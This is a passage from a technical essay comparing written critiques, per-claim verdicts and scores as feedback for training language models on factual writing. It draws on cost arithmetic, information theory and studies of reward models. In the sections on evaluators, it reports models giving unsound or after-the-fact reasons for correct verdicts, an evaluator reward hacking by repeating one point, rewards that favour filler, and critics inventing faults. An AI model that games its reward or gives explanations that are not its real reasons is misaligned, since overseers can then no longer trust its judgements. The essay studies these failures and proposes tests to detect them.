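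The count should include recruitment, pilot studies and feedback that turns out to be unusable. If 30% of critiques don't help, each helpful one costs 43% more than the average price suggests. A developer also has to separate one-off costs from recurring ones. Human critiques used directly as training data are a recurring cost, while critiques used to train a critic can support thousands of later judgements. In the Skywork study, Liu and colleagues write the budget for preference data as

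$$B\approx c_H N_H+c_1N_1+c_2N_2$$

where $N_H$ is the number of pairs that people verify, $N_1$ the number that models label with the help of human examples, and $N_2$ the number that pass through automatic filtering, each with its own cost per pair. They illustrate this with assumed prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 and a budget of $50,000. One suggestion is to buy 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels, then filter several million more pairs. But the first two purchases already use up the whole budget, and each million filtered pairs would add $10,000. Even a cent per item matters at this scale.

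Using critiques adds the cost of writing and checking revisions. But when models do the work, a method that uses critiques can still be cheaper per prompt than one that uses only scores. Suppose that checking an answer with a search engine costs 1 unit, and that writing an answer, a critique or a revision costs 0.1. GRPO with eight answers per prompt then costs 8.8 units, because it has to check all eight. Writing and checking one draft, criticising it, and writing and checking one revision costs 2.3, so the same budget would cover almost four times as many prompts. The advantage shrinks if the method samples many revisions, as ILF and FenCE do, and disappears if a cheap verifier can replace the search.

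A fair experiment on factual text would therefore give each method the same total budget for human labor, searches and model calls, but allow the budget to be divided differently for each. One generator would be trained on whole-answer scores, another on claim-level verdicts, and a third on the same verdicts with written corrections. The experimenter would then compare their factual precision and number of supported claims in text about people who were not in the training data. Wu and colleagues came closest to this test. They spent about the same per question on two kinds of feedback, but turned both into scores.

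## How much more a critique tells the learner

No one has yet run an equal-budget comparison on factual text, so predictions of its result have to rely on arithmetic and theory. The critique "She died in 1978, not 1987" contains more information than the score "3/5". But a generator benefits only from information that helps it write better answers, and a training method may discard some of that. A critique can therefore be far more informative than a score without teaching the generator much more.

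### Counting bits

The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If feedback can take several forms with probabilities $p_i$, it carries on average

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

bits. Suppose that each of the five claims about Halvik is true with probability 0.6, independently of the others. All five are then true only 7.8% of the time. An evaluator who reports just "pass" or "fail" will nearly always report a failure, so the report carries little information.

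| Feedback on the biography | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether all five claims are true | 0.39 |
| The number of true claims | 2.16 |
| A verdict on each claim | 4.85 |
| The verdicts and the correct year of death | 11.49 |

The last row assumes that the correct year is equally likely to be any of 100 candidates, so naming it adds $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits.

Claim verdicts close part of the gap between a score and a critique without using natural language. A score of 3/5 leaves ten possibilities for which three claims are true, and the verdicts show which three. They close 40% of the gap between the pass/fail bit and the full critique, and 29% of the gap between the count and the full critique. The rest of the gap is the correct year, which the critique gives. The verdict "contradicted" rules out 1987 but leaves every other year open, even if the evaluator splits the answer into smaller claims.

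A table cell containing "1978" holds the same 6.64 bits as a sentence giving the year, so this part of the critique's advantage comes from including the correction, whether or not it is in prose.

Real verdicts carry less information than the table suggests. A model that knows little about Halvik will probably get several facts wrong, so one verdict partly predicts the next. Checkers also make mistakes. If a checker accepts 47% of the unsupported claims, as the original FActScore pipeline did, but never rejects a true one, its five verdicts carry only 1.73 bits about which claims are true, less than a reliable count would. A critic who names the right year nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random, still supplies 5.5 bits, though the generator can't tell which corrections are wrong.

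The value of the correction also depends on what the generator already knows. According to the blog post *bits per sample*, which compares pretraining with reinforcement learning, a learner with probability $p$ of giving the right answer gets $-\log_2 p$ bits from being told that answer, but at most $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits from being told only "right" or "wrong".

| Chance that the generator gives the right year | Bits from the year itself | Bits from "right" or "wrong" |
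|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.01 |

A correction gives the learner little more information than a verdict when the generator is right half the time, but about 80 times as much when it is right once in a hundred attempts. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, describes a small test close to this case, in which a learner had to memorise one random value out of $N$. In theory, a learner that sees the value needs a constant number of attempts, while one that receives only "right" or "wrong" needs a number proportional to $N$. The post reports that 60 training runs matched this prediction.

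A better-designed score would narrow the difference. For example, if the score shows whether a guessed year is too early or too late, the learner can find the right year among 100 in at most seven guesses.

### Which bits help, and which bits training uses

Some of the information in a critique is useless to the generator. If a critic has 16 equally likely ways of wording the same correction, the choice among them adds four bits that reveal nothing about Halvik. But a few bits can also make a large difference to the score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about choosing one of $N$ fixed candidates, which it proves conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits. When FenCE picks the best of ten versions of a biography, the choice conveys at most 3.3 bits, but the best version may have half as many errors as the worst.

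The 6.64 bits about the year also lose most of their value when the next prompt is about another botanist.

Training methods then discard information that the evaluator has already produced. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which trains models to write factual answers with calibrated confidence, checks each claim separately and then adds up the results:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon)$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not, and $\epsilon$ is a small penalty per claim that discourages padding. The Halvik biography gets $3-5\epsilon$ whichever three of its claims are true, so the reward keeps 2.16 of the 4.85 bits. GRPO loses a little more information by subtracting the group average, so a group whose answers have one and two true claims out of five gets the same advantages as a group with three and four.

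Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how little information an entire training run may use. Its mathematics run had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per scored answer. The run needed correspondingly little capacity, since training an add-on to the model's weights with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion.

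A pass/fail score conveys at most one bit per answer. If each of those 320,000 scores showed only whether the generator had given the correct year of death, and it was correct 1% of the time, the scores would total about 26,000 bits. That is enough to convey at most 3,900 years of death, even if training used all of the information.

### A theory of learning from critiques

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical form to the intuition that better feedback speeds up learning. In their setting, a learner gives an answer, reads feedback on it and tries again. A reward measures how good each answer is, but the learner never sees the reward. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of the problem that determines both the reward and the feedback. It rules out hypotheses that the feedback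 contradicts.

The transfer eluder dimension measures difficulty by how long a learner can remain in doubt. It is the length of the longest sequence of answers in which each answer's value is still uncertain when the learner tries it. An answer's value is uncertain if two hypotheses can agree with all the feedback so far and still disagree about how good that answer is. When the dimension is low, feedback on a few answers settles the value of all the others.

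Xu and colleagues work out the measure for a hidden solution of $L$ steps, each with $S$ options. A lock with five dials of ten digits is an example:

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of difficulty | Lock with $S=10$, $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: whether every step is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Place of the first error | $S\cdot L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 |
| Demonstration of the full solution | constant | 1 |

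With only the reward, a learner opening a combination lock may have to try every combination. If it knows the first wrong dial, it can solve the dials one at a time, trying up to ten digits on each. A correction gives it the right digit for that dial, and a demonstration gives it the whole combination, so it doesn't have to search at all.

The drop from 100,000 attempts to 50 comes from knowing where the error is, which a number can convey. The 100,000 figure also assumes an all-or-nothing reward, whereas factual precision is more like a lock that displays how many dials are right. The learner can turn one dial at a time and watch whether the count changes, which takes at most 46 attempts. With a verdict on every dial, it can search all five at once and needs at most ten. Partial scores and verdicts therefore remove the exponential part of the difficulty without any words, and corrections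 remove the remaining dependence on $S$.

An appendix to the paper describes a case in which the learner needs only verdicts. The hidden solution is a string of $L$ zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each position right or wrong. The measure is 1, while a learner with only the reward needs time of order $2^L$. When a claim has just two possible values, such as whether Halvik ever married, "wrong" implies the correction. A year of death has many more possible values, so "wrong" rules out only one and leaves the learner to search the rest.

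Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback lets the learner distinguish any two hypotheses with different rewards. In a test of accuracy, the comment "Beautifully written" would not meet this condition. If the feedback is random text, the measure is infinite. It can also be infinite for an easy problem, such as one where the feedback identifies the best answer but doesn't reveal the rewards of the others. The measure is used to set an upper limit on how badly a good learner will do, so the table is not a forecast of learning speed.

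The results assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. The learner must also know which answers a given hypothesis favours and be able to tell whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. The feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

Occasional misjudgements satisfy the last condition if they aren't systematic. A systematic error adds a loss on every attempt that further attempts don't reduce.

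The theory also concerns learning in context, where the learner gathers feedback on one problem and reasons about it without updating its weights. Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm, HELiX, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet play Battleship and Minesweeper with language feedback. HELiX did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting, but the test compared ways of using feedback, not critiques with scores. For factual text, the theory describes how quickly a model could correct the Halvik biography with a critic available, but not how training on that correction would affect the model's biographies of other people.

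### When successes are rare

The closest result for weight updates comes from Song and colleagues, who prove a limit on learning from rewards that are nearly always zero. Training estimates a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, by averaging over attempts. Consider one component of it. A failed attempt has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of attempts that succeed, and let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and the mean square of the contributions from successes. Over all attempts, the mean is $\varepsilon m$ and the mean square is $\varepsilon s^2$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

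$$\frac{|\varepsilon m|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon s^2}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\frac{|m|}{s}\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Averaging over $N$ attempts improves this ratio by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so estimating even one component reliably takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts.

The proof applies to early training, when the model still answers much as it did at the start, and to a simple algorithm that doesn't subtract the average reward. GRPO does subtract it but, like the simpler algorithm, learns nothing until a sampled answer succeeds.

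For an answer that passes only if every claim is true, $1/\varepsilon$ depends heavily on length and accuracy:

| Chance that each claim is true | 5 claims | 15 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13 | 2,100 | 4.5 million |
| 80% | 3 | 28 | 810 |
| 95% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

An all-or-nothing reward therefore doesn't work for long answers from a weak generator, but it works for those from a strong one. The binary reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used is easier to earn than the table suggests, because an answer fails only if a source contradicts it.

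The bound matters little when scores give partial credit. At 60% accuracy, a biography with five claims has a factual precision of zero only 1% of the time, so nearly every attempt gives the learner some signal. The remaining difficulty is separating one claim's effect on the score from the effects of the others.

Answers in which a particular claim is true average one more true claim than answers in which it is false, if all claims are independent and equally likely to be true. The other $n-1$ claims vary at random, so a comparison over $N$ answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{(n-1)/N}$. Making the effect twice the standard error takes $4(n-1)$ answers, which is 16 for five claims and 116 for thirty. The number of attempts needed grows linearly with the number of claims, whereas it grew exponentially with the all-or-nothing reward.

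However, the bound applies again to any single fact that the generator rarely gets right. Suppose it writes the correct year, 1978, in 1% of its biographies of Halvik. By the same reasoning, it takes about 390 biographies to detect from factual precision that 1978 scores better. Verdicts on each claim remove the noise from the other sentences, but the generator still needs about 100 attempts to write 1978 once, whereas a critique can supply the year after one attempt. During those 100 attempts, the generator will probably sometimes leave out the year, which also avoids the penalty, so scores will teach it to omit the fact before it ever states it correctly.

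Song and colleagues' second method, predicting critiques, might help while successes are rare. But their proof covers only how the parameters change, not whether the answers improve.

### Many scores or a few critiques

Defenders of scores can reply that the total effect of the feedback matters more than how much information it gives per answer. If scores are easy to collect, a developer can gather enough of them to have a greater effect than a few detailed critiques.

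Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, although it comes from mathematics. They accept that $k$ scored answers to a prompt supply only $k$ times the entropy of one score, at most $k$ bits for a pass/fail reward. But those bits are easy to separate from the noise, because features that affect the score correlate with it consistently across new answers, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning has no score to show which features of a target answer matter, so the model must learn all of them.

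To test this, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school word problems while letting only a handful of parameters change. With 13 trainable parameters, which take up 26 bytes, GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. With 120 parameters the figures were 95% and 84%. (Another table in the paper puts the untrained model at 88.2%, so the size of the gain depends on the evaluation setup.)

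The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) generalises the argument and labels it speculative. It argues that scores provide few bits, but all of them concern the task, whereas most of the bits in a target text concern incidental wording. It adds that learning from scores works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, so scores could not teach a language from scratch.

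This condition distinguishes learning a habit from learning a fact. A habit, such as leaving out awards the generator can't recall with confidence, may require only a small change and applies to answers about anyone, so the 116 answers needed to detect its effect can be about 116 different people. But the generator can learn that Halvik died in 1978 only from attempts about Halvik, however easy it is to get scores for answers about other botanists.

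Theorists have studied the related question of whether a score for a whole attempt can replace a score for each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) concludes that whole-attempt scores are not inherently worse statistically if the data cover the relevant attempts well enough. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the two kinds of score as equivalent up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

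Such a factor can be large. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), whole-attempt labels require about 6.7 times as many examples as step-level labels for chains of 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many for 100 steps. Both ratios follow $n/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of steps. If the same formula held for claims, training on 30-claim biographies would require nearly nine times as many whole-answer scores as sets of per-claim verdicts. The condition about coverage matters even more, because if no sampled biography contains 1978, the scores don't cover the case the generator needs to learn.

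More scores also can't remove an error that they all share. If a scorer's ratings have random error with variance $\sigma^2$ and a constant bias $b$, the average of $N$ ratings has a mean squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+b^2$$

and only the first term shrinks. The blog post's argument assumes a perfectly specified reward, which factual scores are not.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) shows such a bias in the reward that FactGRPO uses for long factual answers. That reward combines the numbers of supported and total claims with a relevance term that has little influence. Every method that answered at length included true statements that didn't address the question in about two-fifths of its long answers, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of such statements. Collecting more of these scores would teach the generator to add this filler more reliably. A critic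 could point out the filler in words, but a critic with a consistent bias would do the same kind of damage.

Scoring factual text also often takes substantial resources. In the earlier example, checking an answer with a search engine used 1 unit of the budget, and writing an answer or a critique used 0.1. A budget of 100 units therefore covers 91 scored answers or 83 answers with critiques, so choosing critiques means only slightly fewer answers.

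Choosing between scores and critiques becomes a real tradeoff if a small scorer can replace the search. At 0.05 units per check, the same budget covers 667 scored answers, or eight for every search-based critique. Li and colleagues built such a scorer.

Existing experiments don't show whether eight scores are more useful than one critique. The "correct/incorrect" control by Song and colleagues removed the location of the error along with the explanation. DeFacto's editing results are about repairing existing summaries, and FenCE's ablation doesn't include verdicts without critiques.

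To settle the question, the equal-budget comparison would also have to separate the effect of the feedback's content from that of the training method. SDPO makes this possible because its teacher can read any feedback as text. Four generators could learn by SDPO from the same checked biographies, each with a different kind of feedback: the count of true claims, the verdicts, the verdicts with bare corrections such as "1978", or the verdicts with full critiques. A fifth would learn by GRPO from cheap scores, with its reward tuned as carefully as possible. Each would train at several budgets, since the argument for many scores is about what happens as their number grows.

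The experimenters would sort facts by how often the untrained generator stated them correctly, and would test the generator separately on people from the training set and on new people. They would not count filler as true claims. If GRPO caught up on new people as the budget grew, the reply would be right about habits. If corrections helped only with people in the training set, and mostly with facts that the generator had almost never stated, then the generator would have learned little from their extra bits besides those facts. If full critiques did better than bare corrections on new people, that would be the clearest sign that the generator had learned something from the explanation itself.

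## Whether critiques explain the judgement

A generator can learn from an explanation only if the explanation is sound. Supporters of critiques often treat explanation as an advantage that any critique brings. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, holds that critiques make rewards easier to interpret because they can give the reasons for a score and suggest improvements. But a critique can explain a judgement in three different senses:

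- A person can check the judgement, because the critique names the fault and points to evidence.
- The critique gives the evaluator's real reason for the verdict.
- Someone who reads the critiques can tell what training has taught the generator.

### A right verdict with a wrong reason

Suppose the library catalogue lists a 1990 reprint of Halvik's field guide. A critic checking the claim that Halvik died in 1987 reads the entry and writes, "Contradicted. Halvik published a book in 1990, so she can't have died in 1987." The verdict is right, since the obituary gives 1978, but the reason is wrong, because a book can be reprinted after its author dies. Anyone who opens the catalogue can find the mistake. The critique may still accurately describe how the critic reached its verdict.

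A critic might object to nearly every date in biographies of obscure people and only then look for a reason. For one biography, it finds the subject's obituary and writes, "She died in 1978, not 1987." This critique is true and easy to check, but it isn't why the critic objected. The problem shows up in the next biography, where the date is correct and the critic objects anyway.

The harm from a false reason depends on how training uses it. A score computed from the verdict penalises the death date of 1987 whatever reason the critic gave. But a reviser that follows the critique about the reprint may write that Halvik died after 1990, which is further from the truth than 1987, and fine-tuning on that revision then teaches the generator to repeat the error.

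Even a true critique may not show what the generator learned. In Text2Grad, training on the critique "1978, not 1987" only makes 1987 less likely, but someone reading it might conclude that the generator has learned the correct year. Self-distillation can also reward stock phrases, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the feedback.

### Evaluators that guess well

Many evaluators now write a critique before they judge. A generative reward model, for example, reads a prompt and two answers, compares the answers in writing and chooses the better one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on its choice and not on the critique. The reward is 1 if the model chooses the answer that people preferred and 0 if not.

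*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that training a model on whether it picks the better of two answers rewards guessing. A mathematics problem has so many possible answers that a correct one nearly always comes from valid reasoning, but a random choice between two answers is right half the time. When a guess is right, GRPO reinforces the whole response, even if the critique is unsound.

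One study compared models' critiques with critiques that people had written for the same pairs of responses in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences on general, technical and multilingual prompts. Among the pairs where a model chose the correct response, its critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, right answers with invalid solutions were very rare.

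Simple arithmetic suggests that rates like these are to be expected. If an evaluator understands some pairs and guesses on the rest, and its overall accuracy is $a$, then the share of its correct choices that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

Gemini chose correctly on 82.1% of the HelpSteer3 pairs and Claude on 80.4%, which gives calculated rates of 22% and 24%. The measured rates of flawed critiques are somewhat higher. Some of the difference may arise because the measure counts a critique as flawed if its main points overlap too little with those of the human critique, even if it gives a different but sound reason.

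In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one for its structure and states that both are factually correct. According to the human critique, the other answer contains historical inaccuracies. The evaluator's choice alone does not reveal that it overlooked them.

The proposed remedy, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for agreeing with the human critique:

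$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda s & \text{if the choice is right}\end{cases}$$

GPT-5-mini extracts the main points of both critiques, and $s$ is 1 if their F1 overlap exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. On 49 critiques the team labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right only 49% of the time when it judged directly whether a critique was correct, but 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

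Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted the bonus, and the team kept updating that model as the evaluator's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on the pairs with human critiques, and rewarding only the choice on the others, worked worse than never giving the bonus.

With the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter evaluator's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, which doesn't match its own seven results.) The critiques also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs by making only the changes suggested in the critiques, 87.2% of the results were correct, compared with 82.3% using critiques from an evaluator trained on choices alone. Reward hacking also occurred here, as the evaluator eventually learned to repeat the same point.

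### Better ways to reward the reasons

A later test casts doubt on the size of the benefit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, retrained RM-NLHF on newer models, using 60,000 pairs of which 12,000 had human critiques. Average accuracies on seven benchmarks were:

| Evaluator | Choices only (%) | RM-NLHF (%) | EnGRICH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

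RM-NLHF was level with training on choices alone. EnGRICH, the team's own method, checks a critique point by point. One model lists the points that a good critique of the pair should make, having learned from human critiques what to look for. Another marks each point as made correctly ($m$), missing ($u$) or misstated ($e$), and the critique earns

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Suppose a comparison of two Halvik biographies should make four points. A critique that makes two of them and omits the other two scores 0.67, while one that makes two, omits one and misstates one scores 0.57. A false reason therefore lowers the score more than a missing one, which is what someone revising the text needs.

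For Gemma3-12B, this bonus cut the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. The model's score on a stricter measure of overlap with the human critiques rose only from 15.0 to 19.4 out of 100. Some of EnGRICH's lead may come from Qwen3.7-Max, the teacher model that derived the reference points.

Training on choices alone can also make the reasons worse than they were at the start. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human critiques into separate reasons and counted how many an evaluator also gave. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often a correct choice came with an unsound reason. Both then trained evaluators that earned a reward only if the choice was right and the reasons matched a reference:

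| Measure | Before training | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 (%) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing (%) | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing (%) | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B (%) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the last comes from Lai and colleagues. Lai and colleagues' smaller model improved slightly on the same measure after training on choices alone, from 45.8% to 44.6% (lower is better).

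In one case from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the answer that labelled its advertisements "Under 100 Characters" but did not check their length, which resembles careless fact-checking. The larger o3 made the same choice, but it checked the limit and found that the other answer left out the product's name. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

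An evaluator's unsound reasons matter even if the generator receives only a score. Lai and colleagues trained one generator with each of two evaluators that had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%. The first evaluator gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices and the second for 40%. Rewards kept rising with both, but the generator trained with the first evaluator collapsed on benchmarks while the other improved. Across the handful of evaluators they tried, mostly versions of two Qwen models, accuracy correlated only weakly with the generator's later performance (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of cases where both the choice and the reason were right correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96).

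These correlations depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether other models' reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, it judged 5.6% of its own reasons unsound, the lowest rate of any model. For two of the three datasets, it had the preferred answer before writing the reference reasons, so those references are themselves explanations written after the fact.

Agreement with a reference shows that a reason is the sort a person would give, but not that the evaluator relied on it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons but not the choice, the evaluator learned to make choices that contradicted its reasons. They also cite earlier work in which a model's written reasoning often justified a biased decision instead of causing it. All four of these studies used general preference pairs, so their rates may not hold for verdicts on single claims.

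### Whether writing a critique improves the score

A critique that doesn't give the real reason might still lead to a more accurate score. Two early studies tested this on reward models that output a number.

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model criticise each answer, then trained a reward model to score the answer and critique together. The same language model also wrote critiques for the test answers. With 5,000 preference pairs for training, average accuracies over the four parts of RewardBench, a test of choosing between two answers, were:

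| Starting model | No critiques (%) | Critiques by Llama-2-7B-chat (%) | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained only | 49.7 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Command 35B, pretrained only | 56.5 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Command R 35B, already tuned on preferences | 69.5 | 61.2 | 70.4 |

Good critiques helped the untuned models a lot. The 35-billion-parameter model improved more from 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques than from 200,000 pairs without critiques. Weak critiques lowered the tuned model's average by eight points, and critiques from four other models also lowered it. On PandaLM, another preference test, even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered its accuracy from 63.4% to 51.3%.

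Some of the benefit must come from having GPT-4 Turbo read the test answers. As a control, Ye and colleagues asked a different critic, Command R+, to score the test answers directly. Its scores were much worse on reasoning than those of the reward models that read critiques, so the gain didn't come only from copying the critic's judgement. But Ye and colleagues did not train a generator with any of these reward models.

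Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the stronger critic. In their method, Critic-RM, which dates from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B learns from its own critiques:

1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The team keeps a preference pair only if the answer that people preferred has the higher average score.
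3. The model ranks or summarises the critiques of each remaining answer, and the best two go into the training data.
4. The model learns to write such critiques, and then to score an answer after criticising it.

The ranking version scored 90.5% on RewardBench, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. Averaging over 32 critiques per answer raised its score to 91.0%. Training without the filter worked poorly. The gain was smaller on QA Feedback, the test closest to factual writing, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to about 60%.

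Critic-RM's filter has the weakness that RM-NLHF later addressed. It tests whether the scores agree with people's preferences, so a critique that praises the right answer for its bullet points can pass. The ranking step may remove some of these critiques, but the model that wrote them also ranks them. FenCE's filter works similarly but uses verdicts on single claims.

### Invented faults

A critic can also object to something that isn't wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers trained CriticGPT using the ratings.

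CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its drafts caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working without it.

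More thorough critiques also contained more invented problems, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by sampling 28 critiques and choosing among them by quality plus a bonus for each passage criticised. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. When a second reviewer checked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic therefore found real problems that people had missed, but roughly three-quarters of its reports were wrong or not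 serious. Some contractors may have agreed because the critique was persuasive.

For factual claims, the damage depends on how accurate the generator already is. Suppose a critic catches 80% of false claims and wrongly objects to 5% of true ones. For a biography with 30 claims, it would produce on average:

| False claims | Real errors caught | Faults invented | Share of critiques that are invented (%) |
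|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.35 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.45 | 64 |

The same critic goes from mostly helpful to mostly harmful as the generator improves. A scorer with the same error rates would also penalise true claims, but it wouldn't replace them with false ones. The small hand check of FenCE's critiques is weak evidence about this risk, because the critiques had already passed a filter based on human labels.

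One defence is to have another model check the critic's objections. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 does this for mathematical proofs and penalises critics for invented defects. For factual text, the checker could open the cited source and look for the passage that supposedly contradicts the claim.

### Verdicts with links

Critics of written feedback can argue that the source is the most useful part of an explanation. If a table marks "She died in 1987" in a biography as contradicted and links to the right line of the obituary, a reader can check the verdict in seconds. A paragraph about the biography's dates makes further claims that also need checking, and fluent prose may make readers less likely to check them.

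This argument is convincing for most factual claims. The critique "Halvik died in 1978, not 1987, according to her obituary" is better than the paragraph mainly because it is already close to a table row. An overall score of 3/5 gives readers nothing to check, so they would have to repeat the research.

Links work less well when the evidence needs interpretation. If the obituary is for Halvik's aunt of the same name, the link looks convincing, and only a sentence about the family would reveal the mistake. An unverified claim has no passage to link to, so the evaluator should list the searches it ran. The weak agreement between DeFacto's annotators showed that reading the source doesn't settle every case either.

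Verdicts are better for showing what training rewarded. With the verdicts and the formula, anyone can recompute every answer's score and see that removing the medal from the answer raises its score. But they can't tell from this what the generator will learn to do on new prompts, where it might, for example, pad its answers with true generalities.

### How to test an explanation

To find out whether a critique gives the real reason for a verdict, an experimenter can change the evidence it cites and see whether the verdict changes with it. If the critic really rejected 1987 because of the obituary, its response should depend on the obituary as follows:

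| Change to the sources | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The obituary gives 1987 | Supported |
| The obituary gives 1981 | Contradicted, with 1981 as the correction |
| The obituary is missing | Unverified |
| A passage about her studies has new wording | Contradicted, with 1978 as the correction |

A critic that objects to every date would fail the first row, and one that recalls 1978 from its own training would fail the second. Over many claims, the experimenter can measure how often the verdict changes after an edit to the cited evidence that should change it, then subtract how often it changes after an edit to uncited text. If those rates are 90% and 5%, the verdict depends heavily on the cited evidence. If they are 30% and 25%, the critiques mostly don't explain the verdict, however well they match what a person would write.

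A related experiment tests whether the written reason affects the verdict. The experimenter stops the critic after it writes its reason, replaces "the obituary gives 1978" with "the obituary gives 1987", and lets the critic continue without access to the sources. If the critic still answers "contradicted", it had probably reached its verdict before it wrote the reason.

Finding out whether critiques reveal what the generator was taught requires testing the generator. Before training, one group of people would read the critiques and predict how the generator's biographies of new people will change, for example that it will name fewer awards but just as many dates. A second group would predict the changes from the verdicts and links alone. If both groups predict equally well, the prose has added nothing to the first group's understanding of the training.
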